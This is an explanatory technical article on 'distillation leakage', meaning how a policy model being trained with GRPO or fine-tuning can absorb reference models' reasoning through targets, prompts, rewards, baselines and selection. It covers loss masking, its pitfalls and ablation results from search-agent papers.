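# Keeping a model from absorbing other models' reasoning during training

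## What is distillation leakage, and why try to prevent it?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every token that could come next. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, then put it through post-training, the later stages that teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Other models now help in most of those later stages by writing example answers, criticising drafts, picking the better of two responses, or assigning the scores that training uses as rewards.

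Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs or token probabilities. Distillation leakage is the unintended version, in which a model picks up another model's reasoning from a training procedure that was meant to work by other means. Developers sometimes want to use other models' work to train a model without having it adopt their reasoning. For example, a team might show a model three other models' attempts at a proof so that it gets better at spotting mistakes, without wanting it to start writing proofs the way those three do.

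### One training step

The policy is the model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means whatever chooses the next action (here, the next token). A reference model is another model whose outputs the policy reads, or that the policy is compared with during training. The panel is the set of reference models in one training run.

In one possible training step, the training code draws a question, such as a competition maths problem, and each panel member writes an attempt. The code pastes the attempts below the question, and the policy writes several answers to the combined prompt. A judge (a model that scores answers) then gives each of the policy's answers a reward. For a maths problem with a known solution, a simple check can replace the judge. The reward is then an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Finally, an optimiser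 adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers that fix its probabilities) to make better answers more likely and worse ones less likely.

"Better" here is relative to the other answers in the group. The advantage of an answer is how much better it scored than the others that the policy sampled for the same question, and it sets the sign and size of the update. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, the formula is

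A = (r − r̄) / (s + ε)

where r is the answer's reward, r̄ the group's mean reward, s the group's standard deviation, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.625, and the advantages come to roughly +0.9, −1.5, −0.3 and +0.9. So the half-right answer gets pushed down, because the group did better than that on average. And if every answer in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

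That last case is a problem for small models, which often fail a hard question every time. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, addresses it with a single reference model, which it calls the teacher. The teacher had 27 billion parameters, three to 34 times as many as the policies, which had between 0.8 and 9 billion. Whenever the policy got a question right less than half the time, the code could build a second prompt containing the question, a correct solution from the teacher and a wrong one from the policy. The teacher had condensed both solutions, and the prompt did not reveal which was which. The policy then wrote a new group of answers, which went into the update together with its answers to the question alone. Another kind of prompt listed only the policy's own failed attempts. The policy never had to reproduce the teacher's text,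 but the teacher did judge free-form answers.

### Imitation, reinforcement, and a hybrid

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a finished text, and training raises the probability of each token in it given the tokens before it. Training minimizes a loss, which for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 2.3 for a token given 10% probability and about 0.1 for one given 90%. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a per-token update and contrasts it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on whole responses and also shows the model which kinds of response to avoid.

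In the strict sense, distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher assigns 60% to "so", 30% to "therefore" and 10% to "hence". Fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote shows the student only one of those words, while strict distillation trains it towards all three percentages, and does the same at every position. In the loose, everyday sense, to distill is to "train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger model", as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his book.

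The two senses are closer than they look. Write q for the teacher's distribution and p for the student's. The average loss of a student that learns to predict the teacher's text is the cross-entropy H(q, p), and

H(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the teacher's own entropy, which training the student doesn't change. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and is zero only when they match. So training on enough of a teacher's text moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, even though the text doesn't include those probabilities. A developer who fine-tunes on a panel's answers is therefore distilling the panel, whatever the purpose of the fine-tuning.

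Reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples looks much safer, because the policy isn't given a text to copy. An outcome reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information about an answer that may run to thousands of tokens, so it can convey very little of another model's style of proof.

But "it only trains on its own samples" does not settle the matter, because of a hybrid called on-policy distillation. The policy writes the answer, as in reinforcement learning, and a teacher then scores every token of it. Lambert gives the per-token advantage as

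A = log(teacher's probability) − log(policy's probability)

If the policy wrote a token to which it gave a probability of 10% and the teacher would have given 50%, the advantage is about +1.6. If those probabilities are swapped, it is about −1.6. The policy writes every token in the update, but the procedure is still distillation in the strict sense because the score measures only the policy's distance from the teacher. It requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, as Lambert points out, a teacher that splits text into the same tokens as the student, so it usually wouldn't work with a mixed panel of models from different developers. A developer therefore has to ask where the score in any reinforcement learning set-up comes from and how much detail it carries.

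### Two words with several meanings

Many papers use "reference model" for something else entirely. Reinforcement learning can drag a policy a long way from where it started, so developers often add a penalty, again a KL divergence, for drifting from a fixed earlier copy of the policy. The literature calls that copy the reference model; KL anchor is a clearer name for it, and keeps "reference model" free for the members of a panel. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has the word in its KL sense. The experiment there compared two references for the penalty, the fixed base model and the current student itself, and training degraded with the first and stayed stable with the second. Neither is an outside model. A KL anchor holds the policy near its own past, so it brings in no reasoning that the policy did not have at the start of the run. (The policy may well have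 picked up other models' habits earlier, from its original training text. No precaution in a later run undoes that.)

"Leakage" also has related meanings, mostly in work on privileged context, which is information, such as a worked solution, that a model has in training but not in use. In *IdeaAnchor* (2026), a leak is an output that openly refers to the privileged context. With no countermeasure, 100% of outputs did so. Reducing the context to single keywords lowered the rate to 0%, but then only 52% of outputs met the quality criteria. Distillation leakage may not be visible in the text in this way, because a policy can argue just like a panel member without mentioning it. *Leaky Students* (2026) uses the term for another problem, in which an outsider can work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. Its finding is still a useful warning, because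 detectable traces remained even though the reference answers were never part of the student's own training input.

### The four precautions

Developers who want a panel's help without its reasoning have four main precautions to hand.

- They can admit to the panel only models weaker than the policy, so that it offers little superior reasoning to copy.
- They can apply a loss mask, a 0 or 1 for each token that says whether it counts in the training loss, and set the panel's tokens to 0, so that training never pushes the policy to predict them.
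- They can keep the reference models frozen, with weights that receive no updates during the run, so that the panel cannot improve or adapt to the policy along the way.
- They can let the policy grade the answers, as a self-judge (its current weights or a frozen copy), so that no other model's preferences enter the reward.

These four do not form an established method. Researchers have studied each one separately, in work on tool use, debate, distillation and self-grading, but no known study tests all four together. Real systems tend to have only some of them. For example, Lee and colleagues' procedure keeps the teacher's tokens out of the loss and freezes the teacher's weights, but the teacher is much larger than the student and does part of the judging.

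### Reasons for preventing leakage

Probably the best reason to control leakage is that otherwise nobody can tell what an experiment has shown. Suppose a team reports that reading a panel's critiques teaches a policy to reason, and the policy's test scores rise by five points. If one panel member already scored twenty points higher than the policy, copying is the simpler explanation. The results of Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem. Their smallest policy averaged 25.2 on ten language benchmarks before training, 28.7 after reinforcement learning with repeated practice on hard questions, and 33.1 when training also included prompts with candidate solutions. Part of the extra 4.4 points may come from the teacher's solutions, part from weighing a right answer against a wrong one, and part from the policy seeing its own failures collected in one place. The split hardly matters for their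 purpose, because they set out to transfer the teacher's knowledge. But someone who claims that comparison itself improves reasoning needs to know the split, and a benchmark average doesn't show it.

A second reason to prevent leakage is that developers of frontier models have no stronger model to distil from, as Lambert observes. They have begun to use the model as its own teacher. In Lambert's account of Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor, a judge checks the policy's attempts for common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one. Training then moves the policy towards what it would have written with the hint in view. A technique whose gains came from a better model's answers cannot help these developers. A test that uses a strong teacher is also poor evidence of how a method will perform without one, so anyone developing a method for frontier use has to remove the teacher's advantage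 from the experiment.

A policy that imitates another model can inherit its mistakes and mannerisms as well as its skill. A model used as a judge can also pass on its faults. Lambert describes AI-generated preference data as low in noise but high in bias, with side effects that systematically end up in the trained model, and notes that language models tend to favour their own output when they judge. Lee and colleagues found that two forms of distillation lowered their smallest policy's scores on language and video benchmarks outside the training material by an average of 2.5 points, while reinforcement learning on the same data raised them. The drop shrank as policy size increased, to 0.3 points for the largest policy. They attribute the drop to memorised answers and forgotten general skills, not to errors in the teacher, so the result is stronger evidence against imitation in small models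 than it is for inherited faults.

The last reason is contractual. The large developers restrict what customers may do with their models' outputs:

- Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* rule out access to its services "to train competing AI models" without express approval. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, an explanatory page, lists "Using Outputs as training targets for models" among the prohibited uses and allows non-competing tools such as classifiers and summarisers. Among the company's reasons are that a model trained on Claude's outputs would lack Claude's safety measures, and that Anthropic could not monitor its use.
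- OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid users to "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". In its agreement for business customers, in the version of May 2025, OpenAI makes exceptions for classifiers and similar models that the customer keeps in-house, and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models through its services.
- Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bar the use of the services to develop models that compete with them.

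The wording of the terms gives little support for treating a loss mask as a way to comply, even though masked tokens are not training targets. "Develop" and "train" don't distinguish between text that a policy must predict, text that it only reads and a score from another company's model. A competitor that put a closed model on its panel, or used one as a judge, could plausibly be in breach even if it masked all of that model's tokens. Using weaker panel members doesn't obviously help either, because the clauses concern competition with the provider, not which model is better. Developers who worry about the terms are safer using models that they own or whose licences permit the use.

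Most developers want distillation. Lambert holds that leading models now need synthetic data to reach the frontier, and that distillation produces better instruction data at scale than most human writers. It is also cheaper. He estimates that a human preference judgement costs between one and ten dollars or more, and a model's costs less than a cent. Some laboratories organise their work around distillation, with separate groups training specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilling them all into a single model. Lambert names DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as examples. Such projects aim to produce a student that reasons like its teachers. The same result would ruin an experiment on whether a strong model can learn from criticising weaker ones, so whether it counts as a leak depends on what the developer is using the other models for.

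## By which routes can another model's reasoning reach the policy?

A panel member can only affect the policy through something that enters the policy's update, so the formula for the update gives a list of places to check. GRPO, the algorithm behind the advantage formula above, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. In each update, the optimiser moves the weights in the direction

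∇J = average over prompts of (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ cᵢₜ ∇ log π(yᵢₜ | x, hᵢₜ)

where cᵢₜ = Aᵢ + β(π₀/π − 1)

- x is the prompt, meaning the question and anything the training code pastes next to it.
- G is the number of answers in the group, yᵢ is one of them, and |yᵢ| is its length in tokens.
- yᵢₜ is the token at position t of that answer, and hᵢₜ is the part of the answer before it.
- π is the probability that the policy gives the token, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises that probability fastest.
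- Aᵢ is the answer's advantage. With an outcome reward, every token in the answer gets the same one.
- π₀ is the KL anchor's probability for the same token, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the anchor (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*).

The coefficient c therefore sets the direction and size of the update's push on each token of every answer. This version of the formula applies when each batch of answers is used for only one update. Many teams use a batch for several updates, and by the later ones the policy differs from the version that wrote the answers. GRPO then multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and ignores further gains once the ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. This ratio causes problems when a different model wrote the answer.

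*DeepSeekMath* also points out that supervised fine-tuning fits the same general formula, with c equal to 1 and answers from a fixed dataset. The two methods differ in the source of the text and the coefficient each token gets.

Another model can enter through the answers y, the prompt x, the rewards that go into A, the average that A subtracts, or the choice of which questions and answers the sums run over. (A developer could also put another model in the place of π₀. The penalty would then pull the policy towards that model token by token, which is distillation under another name.)

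### The five routes

**Training targets.** The code can put the other model's answer among the yᵢ. If that answer has a positive advantage, the update raises the probability of every token in it, as fine-tuning would, but weighted by A instead of 1. The policy is then trained towards the answer's wording, order of steps and detours, whether or not they helped. A wrong answer from the panel gets a negative advantage, so the policy also learns to avoid patterns in the panel's wrong answers. A loss mask removes these terms from the sum.

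**Prompt text.** The code can paste the panel's text into the prompt x and leave it out of the yᵢ, as Lee and colleagues do. But if a panel member's attempt contains a clever substitution and the policy repeats it, the substitution becomes part of the policy's own answer. It makes that answer more likely to be right, and the update reinforces it. Masking the panel's tokens doesn't affect the policy's copy. The update raises the probability of the substitution when the prompt already contains it, and only experiments can show how much of that increase carries over to the plain prompt (the question alone).

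**Rewards.** When another model judges the policy's answers, its scores determine which answers become more likely. A judge that gives higher scores to a certain style of proof can therefore teach that style without contributing any text. *DeepSeekMath* also tried having a reward model score every step of a solution. The advantage of a token is then the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it, so the judge can score the start of a proof highly and the end poorly.

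Other models can influence the policy through the baseline, the group average subtracted from each answer's score. Even if the policy trains only on its own answers and a simple rule marks them, the code can include the panel's scores in that average. Suppose the policy gets one answer right out of four, for an average of 0.25, and a panel member gets all four right. The joint average is 0.625. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantage of the policy's right answer falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and that of each wrong answer falls from −0.25 to −0.625. If the policy gets all four wrong, its answers alone would give advantages of zero, and it would learn nothing from them. Including the panel member's scores gives each answer −0.5, which pushes the policy away from all four without indicating what to try instead.

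**Selection.** The panel's outputs can decide what the policy trains on. In Lee and colleagues' procedure, a hard question could get the prompt with two candidate solutions only if the teacher had solved it at least once. A panel could also pick among the policy's own answers. If the panel always picks the answer closest to how it would have solved the problem, and the policy fine-tunes on that answer, the policy moves towards the panel's way of reasoning even though the policy wrote the text.

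### How much can each route carry?

Counting bits is one way to compare the routes. The surprise of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the policy gave it. A token at 50% has 1 bit of surprise, and one at 71% has about half a bit. If the tokens of a 1,000-token solution average 0.5 bits, the solution carries about 500 bits that the policy couldn't have predicted. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit per answer, and usually less. It averages 0.47 bits when the policy solves a question in one attempt out of ten, and 0.08 bits when it solves one in a hundred.

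The 0.5 is a reasonable assumption. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, measured how well four small models predicted a peer's correct solutions to questions they had failed. The average loss was between 0.23 and 0.80 per token. If the losses were calculated with natural logarithms, as they normally are in training software, they equal 0.34 to 1.15 bits per token, or roughly 340 to 1,150 bits for 1,000 tokens.

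Most of the remaining routes also carry little information. A judge that scores answers from one to ten can convey up to 3.3 bits per answer, and one that marks ten steps right or wrong can convey up to 10. If a panel member writes five answers to a question and only the number of correct answers enters the baseline, that number has six possible values and conveys at most 2.6 bits per question. A decision to use or skip a question conveys at most 1 bit, and a choice of one answer out of 64 conveys at most 6.

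The prompt route doesn't fit this scheme, because the 1-bit limit on a reward holds only if the policy could have come up with everything in the answer by itself. When the prompt includes a panel member's solution, the answer may contain hundreds of bits of that member's reasoning, and a single bit of reward then reinforces all of it.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses the same kind of count to estimate how much room training needs in the weights. It estimates that supervised learning takes in a number of bits proportional to the number of tokens, while policy-gradient training takes in a constant number per answer. With answers of thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning takes in about a thousandth as much information per token. Thinking Machines concluded that reinforcement learning should need very little room, and tested this with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on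 to the weight matrices. The smallest possible add-on learned as well as full training did. This result fits the argument but is not a tight test, because even that add-on had 3 million parameters, and the paper estimates that the run took in only 320,000 bits.

These counts are upper limits on the information in a signal, and they predict learning rather badly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, although it supplies far more bits. The essay argues that this is because the reward's one bit is entirely about success, while most of the bits in a text are about incidental wording. If so, the 500 to 1 ratio greatly overstates how much better a full solution is at teaching a model to succeed, but it doesn't overstate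 the risk of leakage in the same way, because incidental wording, habits and order of steps are among the things developers want to keep out.

### Small signals over a long run

A limit of 1 bit per answer seriously restricts a single training step but restricts a whole run much less, because the bits add up across answers. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each, for a total of up to 320,000 bits. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on 5.3 million answers, received up to 5.3 million bits. If a complete solution contains 500 bits, those totals equal about 640 and 10,600 solutions.

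When a rule checks the final answer, these bits describe the right answers to the training questions, and none of them come from another model. When another model is the judge, they also carry that model's preferences. A preference can be specified in few bits, since picking one habit out of a thousand takes only about 10.

The pushes also compound if they all point the same way. Suppose that 1% of the policy's proofs argue by contradiction, that the judge slightly favours such proofs, and that each update raises their odds by 5%. After 100 updates they make up 57% of the policy's proofs, and after 200 they make up more than 99%. No single update would have looked alarming. (Real runs are messier than this, and a KL anchor would resist the drift.)

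But rewards can only amplify reasoning that the policy already writes occasionally. The judge in this example couldn't have taught proof by contradiction to a policy that never used it. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* states more generally that reinforcement learning can solve tasks that are relatively few bits away from what the starting model can do, but can't teach something like a language from scratch. Training on another model's full solutions doesn't have this limit, so it can introduce a way of reasoning that the policy has never used.

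### Three ways to share between two models

The study by Liu and colleagues, of Purdue University and Amazon, is useful here because they opened different routes in otherwise matched runs. In the main experiment, they trained two small models side by side, the maths specialist Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the more general Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Each model wrote five answers to each of the same competition problems, and a rule-based checker marked the final answers. The aim was to pass skill between the models, so the study did not test precautions. Both models were updated throughout, so each learned from a peer that was also changing.

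In data-level sharing, the two models pooled their answers. Each trained on its own five and its peer's five, with advantages measured against the average of all ten, so the peer's reasoning could reach the policy through both the target and the baseline. For the peer's answers, the old probability in the probability ratio should be the peer's, but the simplest version of the method used the learner's. With that version, the maths model finished at 58%, against 69% with the peer's probabilities, and the general model peaked near 54% and then fell to 46%. Even with the correction, pooling reduced the pair's average accuracy. It also moved the general model, the weaker of the two, further from its KL anchor than separate training did. That is consistent with the model adopting its peer's text, though the distance alone doesn't show the direction it moved.

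Value-level sharing did not change the answers but mixed the peer's scores into the advantages with a weight of 0.2. Both models did as well as separately trained ones, or better, for most of the run. Adding random noise to the baseline made results worse, so the peer's scores were evidently useful. In a separate check, a joint baseline completely replaced the model's own, which flipped the sign of the advantage on 8% of questions for one model and 10% for the other. In a second pair, Qwen3-4B-Base and Phi-4-mini, the sign flipped on 16% and 31%. The baseline route carries no text and very few bits, but it can reverse the direction of learning on a fair share of questions.

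In outcome-level sharing, a model trained on one of its peer's correct solutions only when it had failed all five attempts at a problem and the peer had succeeded at least once. This training had a weight of 0.1 relative to the main loss. Outcome-level sharing gave the best results of the three. The maths model gained 17.9 points over its untrained version and the general model gained 25.3, compared with 16.9 and 21.5 when they trained separately. Liu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the maths model's extra point could easily be due to chance, though the general model's extra 3.8 points are less likely to be.

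"Outcome" is a misleading name for what passes between the models here. Outcomes determine when the gate opens (the selection route), but the loss is then −log π(y\*), where y\* is the peer's entire solution (the target route). Liu and colleagues argue that the method is not online distillation, because it acts only on failures, runs alongside ordinary reinforcement learning and doesn't match the peer's full probabilities. Those are real differences in degree, but whenever the gate opens, the training is still supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, which is distillation in the everyday sense.

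The target route can carry a lot of information even when it rarely opens. In a batch of 256 questions, the gate opened on nine for one model and seven for the other. The peer solutions came to 21,168 tokens, which added 0.65% to the tokens in the batch. At the surprise the study measured for these two models, the solutions carried roughly 7,000 to 10,000 bits, while the 2,560 right-or-wrong rewards in the same batch carried at most 2,560 bits. The low weight makes a model absorb the text more slowly but doesn't change the text it is trained on.

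In another comparison, the models trained separately, then fine-tuned on each other's successful answers, and ended up 8.1 and 6.9 points below separate training alone. The authors credit the gate and the simultaneous reinforcement learning for the difference. They may well be right, but the fine-tuning also used LoRA and a learning rate twenty times higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate those two features.

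Accuracy, entropy and distance from the anchor can't show whether either model began to reason like its peer. A developer who wants the benefit without the leakage could try a variant that passes on only the fact that the peer solved the question, perhaps by giving the policy more attempts at it.

### Which precaution closes which route?

The loss mask and the self-judge each close one route. A panel of weaker models closes none completely, since a model that is weaker overall can still have knowledge that the policy lacks. On 500 problems, the two Qwen models above both scored about 65%, yet each solved roughly a quarter of the problems that the other failed. Freezing a text, judge or score closes no route, because the policy can still learn from it.

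The entries in this table are inferences from the formula and need to be tested against the evidence. "Narrows" means that less can pass through the route, and "open" means that the precaution has little or no effect on it.

| Route | Weaker panel | Loss mask on panel tokens | Frozen panel and judge | Self-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's tokens are targets | Narrows: less skill to copy, but style and errors still pass | Closes | Open | Open |
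| Panel's text is in the prompt | Narrows, for the same reason | Open: the policy's restatement still counts | Open | Open: the policy may reward its own copying |
| Another model sets the reward | Open: a weak judge still has preferences | Open: a reward is not a token | Open, but the preferences stay fixed | Closes, unless panel text sways the policy's grading |
| Panel's scores shift the baseline | Open: a weak panel lowers the average instead of raising it | Open, if masked answers still count in the average | Open | Open, if the panel's answers stay in the average |
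| Panel's outputs select questions or samples | Narrows: fewer questions that only the panel can solve | Open | Open | Open, unless the policy also does the selecting |

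## What does masking the other models' tokens prevent?

Training code needs a loss mask when another model's text appears in the middle of the policy's answer. Text in the prompt needs no mask because it isn't a training target. But a policy can also stop partway through an answer to query a panel member, much as a model with a search tool stops to run a search. The code inserts the reply, the policy continues writing, and the whole transcript enters training as one answer.

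Write m for a token's mask value, which is 1 if the policy wrote the token and 0 otherwise. The update then becomes

∇J = average over prompts of (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Mᵢ) Σₜ mᵢₜ cᵢₜ ∇ log π(yᵢₜ | x, hᵢₜ)

where Mᵢ = Σₜ mᵢₜ is the number of tokens in answer i that the policy wrote. The mask changes the sum and the divisor. It doesn't change hᵢₜ, the text before each token, so the policy still reads everything the panel member wrote.

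### A transcript with two authors

Suppose the policy must solve x⁴ − 5x² + 4 = 0. It requests a hint, a panel member supplies one, and the policy finishes the solution correctly and receives a positive advantage.

| Part of the transcript | Author | m | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for a hint | Policy | 1 | Such requests become more likely |
| The marker that ends the request | Policy | 1 | The policy becomes more likely to stop here and wait |
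| "Let u = x²." | Panel member | 0 | No direct effect |
| The marker that ends the hint | Training code | 0 | No direct effect |
| "Then u² − 5u + 4 = 0, so u is 1 or 4." | Policy | 1 | This step becomes more likely after this hint |
| "So x is ±1 or ±2." | Policy | 1 | This answer becomes more likely after the lines above |

Without the mask, the update would also raise the probability of the hint, probably by more than it raises the probability of the policy's own words. The push on a written token's raw score, the number the model converts into a probability, is c(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. A token the policy rated at 90% gets a push of 0.1c, and one it rated at 2% gets 0.98c. The policy samples its own tokens from its own probabilities, so it found most of them likely. Another author's text contains more tokens that the policy found unlikely, and each of these has a large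 effect on the weights.

On text that the policy samples itself, the average of ∇ log π is zero, because Σ π ∇ log π = ∇ Σ π and probabilities always sum to 1. Gradient updates unrelated to the reward therefore tend to cancel. On text from another model with distribution q, the average is −∇KL(q‖π), which is the direction distillation moves a student.

In GRPO the advantages in a group sum to zero, so this pull partly cancels too. If every answer in the group had the same length and contained the same hint after the same request, the updates to the hint's probability would cancel exactly. If the answers contain different hints, the update moves the policy towards the hints that accompanied right answers and away from the others, so unmasked GRPO selectively distils the panel's more useful text. At the earlier estimate of half a bit per token, masking an 800-token reply removes about 400 bits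 from the targets.

### Dividing by the right number

Suppose a transcript contains 200 tokens from the policy and 800 from a panel member. The mask sets the loss terms for the panel member's 800 tokens to zero, but the code may still divide the sum by the full length of 1,000. Each of the policy's tokens then has a weight of 1/1,000 instead of 1/200, so the transcript contributes one fifth as much to the update.

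Counting the masked tokens in the divisor distorts training because transcripts differ in how much reference text they contain. If every transcript's weight shrank by the same factor, a higher learning rate would make up for it, and Adam, the most common optimiser, rescales its steps and would cancel most of the difference anyway. Take a group of two answers, each with 200 tokens from the policy. In one, the policy consulted the panel, received 800 tokens and was right, for an advantage of +1. In the other, it consulted nobody and was wrong, for an advantage of −1. Dividing by the number of policy tokens gives each policy token a weight of +0.005 in the right answer and −0.005 in the wrong one. Dividing by the total number of tokens gives +0.001 and −0.005. The policy then learns mostly from answers in which it worked alone, and the longer the panel's replies, the less it learns from using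 them.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models to use a search engine, divides the training objective by the number of tokens that the policy wrote. *Tool-Star* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to combine several tools, reports masking all tool results, but its printed formula has no mask and divides by the full length of the output. The code may well be correct, but anyone who reimplemented the method from the formula would weight the tokens incorrectly.

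### Where masks go wrong

Most masking errors come from losing track of which model wrote which tokens. Code can mark inserted text with tags and compute the mask from them afterwards. But if a panel member's reply contains the closing tag, perhaps because it quotes an example, the mask ends early and the rest of the reply is treated as the policy's own output. It is safer to record each token's source as the transcript grows.

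The mask can also be off by one token at turn boundaries. A language model's output at one position is its prediction for the next, so the code has to shift the mask by one place along with the targets. If it doesn't, the first token of every panel reply becomes a target, and the first token the policy writes after each reply is left out. One token per reply carries little information, but because it is always the first, the policy could pick up a panel member's habit of starting with "Okay".

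Some inserted text comes from neither the policy nor another model. When the policy in *Search-R1* neither searches nor answers, the code inserts the fixed text "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." Jin and colleagues define the mask as 1 for tokens that the model generated and 0 for retrieved tokens, which doesn't cover this text. It should get a 0 because the policy didn't write it, but a labelling mistake would be easy to miss because the text reads so much like the policy's own reflection.

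The mask has to cover both parts of the coefficient c, the advantage and the KL penalty. Code often computes them separately, which makes it easy to mask one and forget the other. An unmasked penalty only pulls the probability of each panel token back towards the anchor's, so it doesn't teach the policy the panel's reasoning, but it can outweigh the rest of the training signal. The penalty's part of c is β(π₀/π − 1), so a token to which the policy gives a thousandth of the anchor's probability contributes about 40 at the β of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, while typical advantages are around 1 in size. The policy almost never writes a token to which it gives such a low probability, but another model might at any time. Jin and colleagues mask the penalty as well. Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by setting its strength to zero.

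Summaries are probably the most serious risk here because they can carry a lot of reasoning. When a transcript grows too long, the code may have a second model condense it and replace the policy's own words with the summary. Code that labels text by its position would then count the summary as the policy's, and training would reward the policy for another model's view of which steps mattered. *Tool-Star* includes a browsing tool that passes web pages to an auxiliary model, whose summary comes back as a tool result and so gets masked. It also includes a tool that replaces an overlong chain of reasoning with a shorter version. Dong and colleagues use this second tool only after training. If it were used during training, its output would need a mask even though it replaces the policy's own reasoning.

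Masking tokens in one loss also does not mask them in the others. *Tool-Star* starts with supervised fine-tuning on transcripts that include tool results, then alternates GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Each of these losses needs its own mask. ReLook, a 2025 method for training models to write web pages, masks a critic model's feedback in the reinforcement learning loss but deliberately adds a separate distillation loss on the same feedback, so the critic's words are still training targets.

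Two quick checks catch most of these errors. The first is a count: the number of ones in the mask should equal the number of tokens the policy's sampler produced. This catches a mislabelled summary but misses the one-token shift, which adds as many tokens as it drops. The second replaces the panel's tokens with random tokens in the list of targets, without changing the text the policy reads. If the loss changes, some panel tokens still count toward it.

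### What happened without the mask

Several teams have run ablations, which repeat a training run with one component removed. Every team trained models to answer factual questions by searching.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each query returned three passages, and the models were rewarded only when their final answer exactly matched the reference answer. The training algorithm was PPO, which is related to GRPO but gets its baseline from a second trained model instead of a group average.

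*ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote five documents per query, each about 30 words long. This is the closest case here to a panel. The document writer had 14 billion parameters and stayed frozen, and its prompt included the question's correct answer. The code could prompt it for useful or misleading documents, and did so for misleading ones more often as training went on. The policy in the ablation was LLaMA-3.2-3B.

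In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the outside source. Their policy wrote a query, then wrote the search results from its own memory, then reasoned about them. The mask covered these results even though the policy had written them. One set of runs rewarded answers that matched the correct ones, and another rewarded answers that matched the most common answer among the policy's own samples.

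The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers, over seven benchmarks for the first two studies and six for the third.

| Study | Policy | Masked text | With mask | Without mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Wikipedia passages | 43.1 | 34.3 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Wikipedia passages | 30.3 | 26.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Documents by a 14B model | 36.07 | 34.53 |
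| Fan and colleagues, reward by vote | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | The policy's own "results" | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| Fan and colleagues, reward by vote | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The policy's own "results" | 48.7 | 44.8 |
| Fan and colleagues, reward by vote | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | The policy's own "results" | 40.5 | 43.5 |
| Fan and colleagues, reward by vote | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The policy's own "results" | 39.3 | 48.4 |

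The largest benefit is in *Search-R1*, where the 7B model did better with the mask on all seven benchmarks. Jin and colleagues call the improvement consistent, which slightly overstates it, because the 3B model did a little better without the mask on two benchmarks, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. (Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the gap there comes to two answers.) Still, training the 3B model was worthwhile only with the mask. Without it, the trained model scored below the 27.0 average of an untrained one that received the retrieved passages along with the question.

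The benefit in *ZEROSEARCH* is much smaller. The mask added between 1.8 and 2.8 points on five benchmarks and nothing on the other two, and Sun and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of the 1.5-point average gain could be due to chance. The smaller benefit doesn't establish that text from a model disrupts training less than text from Wikipedia, because the two studies also differ in policy, algorithm and amount of inserted text. The short documents in *ZEROSEARCH* would have given the unmasked run fewer inserted tokens to train on.

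The most dramatic failure occurred when Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a search engine, the browsing tool and a code interpreter. Without the mask, the reward quickly collapsed to −1 and stayed there. Their reward scheme gives 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for output in the wrong format, so the policy had stopped producing valid transcripts, not just correct answers. This may be because a policy trained to predict tool output starts writing it itself when it should be reasoning or calling a tool.

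They contrast this with an earlier study of a model with a single tool, which did not collapse, and suggest that feedback from several tools makes training less stable. That may be right, but their run also had no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. *Search-R1* had a weak one, and its unmasked models lost accuracy without collapsing. An experiment that varied only the number of tools would settle whether that number affects stability. Masking does not guarantee stability either. Jin and colleagues used the mask with both GRPO and PPO, and found that the reward eventually collapsed under GRPO while PPO stayed stable.

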